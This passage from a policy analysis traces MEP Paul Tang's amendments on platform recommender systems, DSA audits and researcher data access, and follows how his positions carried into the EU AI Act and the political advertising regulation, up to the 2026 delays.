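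None of these proposals would have stopped platforms from paying their auditors. The Commission's text made platforms pay for the audits, and Tang's amendment 678 kept this and added that they must be "external" and "independent". The final law has rules against conflicts of interest, set out in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. For example, an audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. Its fee also must not depend on the result, though the firm may still want the platform to hire it again the next year.

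Amendment 704 would have required platforms to "ensure to apply" an auditor's recommendations, but only if the report contained evidence of wrongdoing, whereas the Commission's version covered every report that was not positive. Tang also kept the sentence that lets a platform explain why it has not followed a recommendation, so it is unclear how binding the new duty would have been.

### What the audits have found

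Nineteen providers published the first audit reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). A year later the audits covered 23 services. Nineteen of those services received a negative overall opinion, according to Compact (2026). Only Stripchat, a pornographic video site, received a fully positive one.

The results look much better when broken down by duty, because a platform can meet most of its duties and still get a negative overall opinion. KPMG (2026) found that the share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72 to 79 percent between the two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. KPMG sells audit services and publishes *Compact*, so it has an interest in showing that audits work. The improvement could also mean that platforms have become better at preparing their paperwork.

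The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks matter most for Tang's argument about amplification. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) shows that X was the only provider to receive negative opinions on these duties in the first round of audits. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a countermeasure, so a platform could pass without showing that the countermeasure works.

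In four cases, auditors gave no opinion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating the provider. This leaves the public without an auditor's view where the Commission suspects a breach, though it makes sense not to prejudge an investigation. Amendment 697 would not have prevented this, because it required only an explanation for a gap, and the investigation would have served as one.

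Auditors of recommender systems also lack the settled standards that financial auditors have. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, platforms and auditors developed their own definitions and methods, so the results cannot be compared. In some cases, the platform set the benchmark that the auditor used to judge it. In the report that X (2025) published, X was responsible for determining which obligations applied to it. The auditor did not check X's separate account of how it had responded to the audit.

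### What researchers can ask for

*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that before the DSA, researchers either worked with a platform or risked legal retaliation. Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, while Piccardi and colleagues did their research without X's cooperation.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes the two routes researchers now have. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as public posts. For non-public data, they need a national regulator to approve them and their project. The regulator in the platform's home country makes the final decision, and for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube that country is Ireland.

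The European Commission set out the detailed rules for non-public data in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, which it adopted on 1 July 2025. Tang's deadline in amendment 1771 would have expired about 20 months earlier, in November 2023. Researchers can request records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and results of tests on new features. They could use such data to study amplification on the platform itself, without recruiting volunteers.

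The rules also created an online portal for applications and a mediation procedure, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. But in December 2025 *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* described "significant legal, technical, and organizational barriers" to access. Szymielewicz wrote that audits and researcher access were both "in their infancy". She gives the example of Facebook's 63 emergency changes around the 2020 US election. Outsiders still know little about what those changes were or whether they worked.

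Tang's amendment 1759 would have let researchers search databases by several criteria, because a database is of little use if they cannot filter it. He asked for the same in the public archive of advertisements. Amendment 1712 would also have kept advertisements there for five years after their last display, instead of one. The final law requires a searchable archive but keeps the one-year limit, so an advertisement from one European election will normally be removed before the next.

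Tang did not try to widen the group of researchers who could apply. Schaldemose wanted to include civil society organisations, while four liberal members, among them Moritz Körner and Sophia in 't Veld, proposed deleting researchers' access.

### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Records of what people read and click can reveal sensitive traits even without names, and this problem also weakens the DSA's advertising rules. In amendment 27 of June 2020, Tang warned that the risk is greatest when someone combines datasets, which a careless researcher could also do.

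Article 40 requires researchers to show that they need the data and can keep it secure. The regulator can make them work in a protected environment, where they analyse the data without taking a copy away. Some studies do not need personal records. A researcher comparing the reach of two posts, for example, may only need to know how many people saw each one.

Platforms also worry about manipulation, since people who know how heavily replies count can organise fake ones. This is a stronger argument against publishing the weights than against showing them to an auditor who must keep them secret. Tang wanted platforms to do both. Parliament's official text shows that his amendment 712 deleted "main" from "main parameters", so very large platforms would have had to publish all the parameters of their recommender systems. The amendment kept the words "very large", although the wording of amendment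 719 might suggest that it deleted them.

The law treats auditors and researchers differently on trade secrets. Platforms must give auditors the relevant data, but can remove confidential information from the published report. When researchers ask for data, a platform has 15 days to object that access would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security. If it objects, it must suggest another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. Tang's amendment 228 would have ruled out trade secrecy as an excuse only when dealing with auditors. It changed a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create a duty. None of his listed amendments would have removed platforms' right to object to researchers' requests.

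### Enforcement around the 2024 elections

On 29 February 2024, Tang asked the Commission about a possible "legal vacuum" before the European elections in June. A new media freedom law would limit how quickly platforms could act against the content of recognised media, and Tang asked whether platforms would have to leave disinformation from such media online for up to 24 hours (Tang, 2024, *Risico van desinformatie op onlineplatforms in de aanloop naar de Europese verkiezingen*). Commissioner Thierry Breton replied on 16 May, three weeks before the vote, that the restriction would not apply when platforms were acting on their DSA duties to reduce systemic risks (Breton, 2024, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*).

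Meanwhile, Tang and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak had written to Breton and his colleague Margrethe Vestager. They wanted very large platforms to turn off personalised recommender systems by default and to stop using systems "based on interaction". The second demand went further than amendment 719, which dealt only with profiling. They suggested acting through DSA guidelines, a revised code of practice, the law's crisis powers or a new initiative.

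In *The DSA, disinformation and the European elections*, Buijs (2024) considers these options unrealistic. Guidelines and codes are not strictly binding. The crisis powers require a serious threat to public security or public health, and even then the platform chooses the measures. The Commission's election guidelines of April 2024 asked platforms to give users meaningful choices over their feeds, but did not ask them to turn personalisation off.

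The Commission did act on access to data. Meta planned to close CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders used to track misinformation on its platforms. On 30 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly because it suspected that closing the tool before the elections would breach Meta's duty to reduce election risks. It gave Meta five working days to respond. Meta added live dashboards for the elections, though Buijs notes that criticism continued.

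The Commission also opened a case against TikTok after Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which a little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, became the frontrunner with the help of a TikTok campaign. It is examining whether TikTok did enough to stop people from manipulating its recommender system. According to Szymielewicz, the public does not know whether TikTok has changed the system since then.

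## How far did Tang carry these positions into AI regulation?

Tang brought his call for yearly audits into the debate on artificial intelligence in July 2020, before there was an AI bill. On the bill itself, he concentrated on facial recognition and other biometric systems. A few of his amendments would have applied to advertising and profiling by platforms, but none named recommender systems. In 2023 Parliament voted to bring the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, but the final law does not list them.

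### The audit clause, reused

In June 2020 Tang asked for stress tests and yearly audits of platforms' algorithms, modelled on those in finance. On 28 July he proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the civil liberties committee's opinion on AI, with "AI applications" in place of algorithms (amendment 18 in Parltrack's *8 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/2013(INI)*, 2020). Auditors would again check against "specified criteria", which he again did not define. This was a bigger gap than before because the clause covered everything from spam filters to medical scanners, and one set of criteria could hardly suit them all.

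Tang proposed replacing a draft paragraph that welcomed AI as an opportunity for faster economic growth with one that opened with fundamental rights. He also proposed deleting a paragraph on how AI could help fight the pandemic.

The other amendments from that day dealt with particular uses. Amendment 54 called for a label on every deepfake (a realistic synthetic video) and strict limits on deepfakes in elections. Amendment 48 called for human oversight and a right of appeal, especially when public authorities use AI to make decisions, and amendment 65 said that people must be able to intervene in what an AI system does as well as supervise it. Amendment 57 asked the Commission to consider "an absolute ban" on facial recognition in public spaces, schools and care facilities. Tang wanted only a moratorium on police use in semi-public places such as airports, lasting until the technology met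 fundamental rights standards and had the public's trust.

### The amendments of June 2022

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The bill banned a few uses of AI and put heavier duties on "high-risk" uses, most of which it listed in Annex III. It required disclosure for some others, such as deepfakes, and left the rest largely unregulated.

Parltrack's *32 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022) lists the amendments Tang tabled to the bill, all dated 13 June 2022. Twenty-five of the 32 concern biometric identification, sorting people by biometric data, or detecting emotions and lies. The table compares his main requests with the bill and the final law.

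| Subject | Commission's bill | Tang's amendment | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people at a distance, for example by face | Ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions | 1244: ban for everyone, in public, private and online spaces | Ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
| Scraping pictures for biometric databases | No ban | 1288: ban on untargeted scraping from social media or CCTV | Ban on untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV |
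| Detecting emotions | Disclosure; high-risk for police and border authorities | 1395: ban | Ban at work and in education, with exceptions |
| Deepfakes | Label, with exceptions | 2274: label, without those exceptions | Label, with exceptions |
| Online advertising | High-risk only for job vacancies | 3241: high-risk in general | High-risk for targeted job advertisements |
| Systems for children; virtual assistants | Not listed | 3096: high-risk in some cases | Not listed |

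Tang had first proposed that the Commission consider a ban on facial recognition, with a moratorium for airports, but he later called for a ban without exceptions. His position on deepfakes had not changed since 2020. He wanted to delete exceptions to the labelling requirement that protected free expression and art as well as police work, so satirists would also have had to label their deepfakes.

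Parltrack's *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that Sippel, a German Social Democrat, also signed the advertising amendment and several of the biometric ones. Her list is almost 14 times as long as Tang's, which suggests that he was a minor participant in this bill.

Amendment 1380 could have affected platforms more than any other on Tang's list, although it does not mention them. It would have banned biometric systems "or other AI systems" that sort people by sensitive attributes or infer those attributes, including gender, religion and political orientation. Read literally, this covers a platform that infers a user's politics from the pages they like, and it would have closed the gap that inferred traits leave in the DSA's advertising rules. However, the amendment is among the rules on biometrics, so Tang may not have had feeds or advertising in mind.

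### High-risk advertising

Amendment 3241 is the clearest extension of his platform work. It would have expanded the high-risk list to include every AI system meant to deliver advertisements to people online.

Take a system that decides who sees an advertisement for expensive short-term loans. It learns that people who read about debt late at night are likely to click, so it shows them the advertisement more often. As a high-risk system, it would have brought its provider these duties:

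1. Identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, here that the system singles out people in financial trouble, and take measures against them for as long as it is in use.
2. Check the training data for errors and bias.
3. Keep logs and technical documentation, including what the system optimises for and how much each parameter matters.
4. Make human oversight possible, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

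The third duty resembles what Tang wanted platforms to tell users about their feeds, but this documentation is mainly for the authorities. Amendment 3241 would also have let providers keep using personal data, so it was much milder than the ban on tracking-based advertising that Tang had sought in the DSA. It was broader in one respect, since it did not exempt advertising based on context. A small news site that used AI to match advertisements to its articles might have faced the same duties as Google.

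High-risk status would probably not have led to the yearly outside audit either, because the Commission's bill let providers check their own compliance for most uses on the high-risk list. Tang did not call for independent audits in any of his 32 amendments to the bill, although he had copied that demand into the AI debate in 2020.

### Children and virtual assistants

Amendment 3096 would have classified two more groups of systems as high-risk. One was AI for children that might seriously affect their development, for example by teaching them about more subjects than a parent could foresee "at the time of the purchase". The wording suggests a smart toy or a learning app. The other was AI, "such as virtual assistants", that people use to make private decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

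Tang tabled this amendment five months before the release of ChatGPT, and it would be a mistake to read it as a position on general chatbots, although parts of it could apply to one that a child uses for homework or an adult for divorce advice. Another amendment, 3238, came closer to the subject by making AI high-risk if it writes articles that look human-written, but Parltrack lists it under Sippel's name and not Tang's. Apart from his amendments on deepfakes, Tang does not appear to have spoken publicly about generative or more advanced AI, in Parliament or since.

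### How recommender systems got into the bill and out again

Sources differ on who was behind the proposal to cover recommender systems. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*, writes that Green lawmakers proposed it. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* credits centre-left lawmakers with obtaining it in the political groups' deal of 27 April 2023. They could both be right if the Greens proposed the provision and the centre-left made it a condition of the deal. Agence Europe reports that it was added in the last weeks of those talks. Tang belonged to the main centre-left group, but that does not show that he pushed for the provision.

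Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Amendment 740 in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) expanded the high-risk list to include the AI that very large social media platforms use to recommend "user-generated content". The list would have covered TikTok's video feed but not a web shop's product suggestions.

In Parliament's version, a system on the list was high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm. A provider could notify the authorities that its system did not pose such a risk, and they then had three months to object. One of Parliament's examples of a significant risk was a high probability of affecting a group "with a low intensity over a long period of time". That description fits the experiments on feeds, which found small effects on each person from systems that millions of people use every day.

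Parliament then negotiated with the Council, whose own position of December 2022 had no such category. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 25 September, sets the positions side by side. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to Parliament's category for AI intended to influence elections or voting. They had put off a decision on recommender systems, marking that row red and leaving the agreed text blank. A second Council note, dated 17 October, records that talks on the whole high-risk list had been "inconclusive" and would resume a week later. Parliament announced a deal with the Council in December 2023. The final Act includes the election category but not the one for recommender systems.

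Parliament adopted the idea as a negotiating position, but it was dropped in the talks with the Council. This is why some accounts say that lawmakers adopted it and others that they rejected it. Bertuzzi is describing the outcome of the talks when he writes that the amendment "was rejected".

The two Council notes give no reason for leaving the question of recommender systems open. The most likely reason is that the DSA already covered them. Recital 118 of the final Act fits this explanation, since it places AI systems embedded in very large platforms under the DSA's risk-management framework.

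The question may also arise again under the Act's high-risk list, which includes AI used in employment and in access to self-employment. Bertuzzi reports that the wording is so vague that it is unclear whether platforms for user-generated content are covered. A video maker's income can depend on how a platform ranks the videos, which was also part of Tang's concern in 2020 about rules on which posts can earn money.

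### One law or two

Project DISCO, the policy site of the technology trade association CCIA, argued during the negotiations that listing recommender systems would overlap with the DSA and "only create more bureaucracy and confusion". There is an overlap, since the DSA already requires risk assessments, audits and explanations of recommender systems. The AI Act also grew out of product law, in which a company checks a product before selling it, and this model is awkward to apply to a feed whose ranking the platform may adjust every week.

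Parliament justified using both laws in recital 40b of its text. It argued that very large social media platforms can strongly influence public opinion and elections, so their recommender systems should meet the AI Act's technical requirements on data, documentation, traceability, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Parliament said that meeting these requirements should then help platforms with their broader duties under the DSA. To limit duplication, the authorities that enforce the DSA would also have enforced this part of the AI Act.

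The first years of the DSA give this argument some support. Platforms have written little in their risk reports about how ranking affects risk, and auditors have mostly checked procedures. Regulators would have had more concrete information if platforms had documented what their systems optimise for and recorded their test results. But the Commission can already demand such information under the DSA, so the gain would have been a standing duty to keep it in a set form.

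Some of the AI Act's requirements would have done little about amplification. In the earlier ranking example, the insult comes first because the system correctly predicts that people will reply to it, so a more accurate system would still put it first. Only the duty to manage risks would have made the platform consider whether a reply should count ten times as much as a like, and the platform would have decided this itself, at least at first.

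Tang kept to the DSA. Most of the measures that he and Van Sparrentak suggested to the Commission in 2024 were available under that law.

### Political advertising

Parliament dealt with profiling in election campaigns in a separate law, Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on political advertising. Tang was a shadow rapporteur for a committee's opinion on the bill, but that does not show which of the limits on profiling, if any, came from him.

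Under Article 18, anyone who uses personal data to target or deliver political advertising online must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained their explicit consent to use it for that purpose. Profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion, is illegal even with consent, and so is targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age.

The regulation is closer to Tang's position than the DSA is, though it still allows some use of personal data for advertising, which he had wanted to ban entirely. Voters who do nothing get no targeted political advertisements. Tang had sought the same kind of default for feeds in amendment 719.

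Most of the regulation has applied since 10 October 2025. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU before that date. Parties there now probably rely more on unpaid posts, which the regulation does not cover. Recommender systems determine how many people see those posts.

### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification law that would delay them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. The European Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It wanted clear start dates and a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

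Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then reached a provisional agreement. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, both institutions still had to adopt it formally and intended to do so before 2 August 2026. Agence Europe reports that the agreement also extends a deadline for digital watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated. By 2 August 2027 the Commission is to limit the Act's requirements where they overlap with sector-specific laws. Critics of amendment 740 had made the same argument about overlap.

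A delay affects the parts of online advertising that are on the list, namely AI that targets job advertisements and AI intended to influence how people vote. It does not affect recommender systems as such, because they are not on the list.
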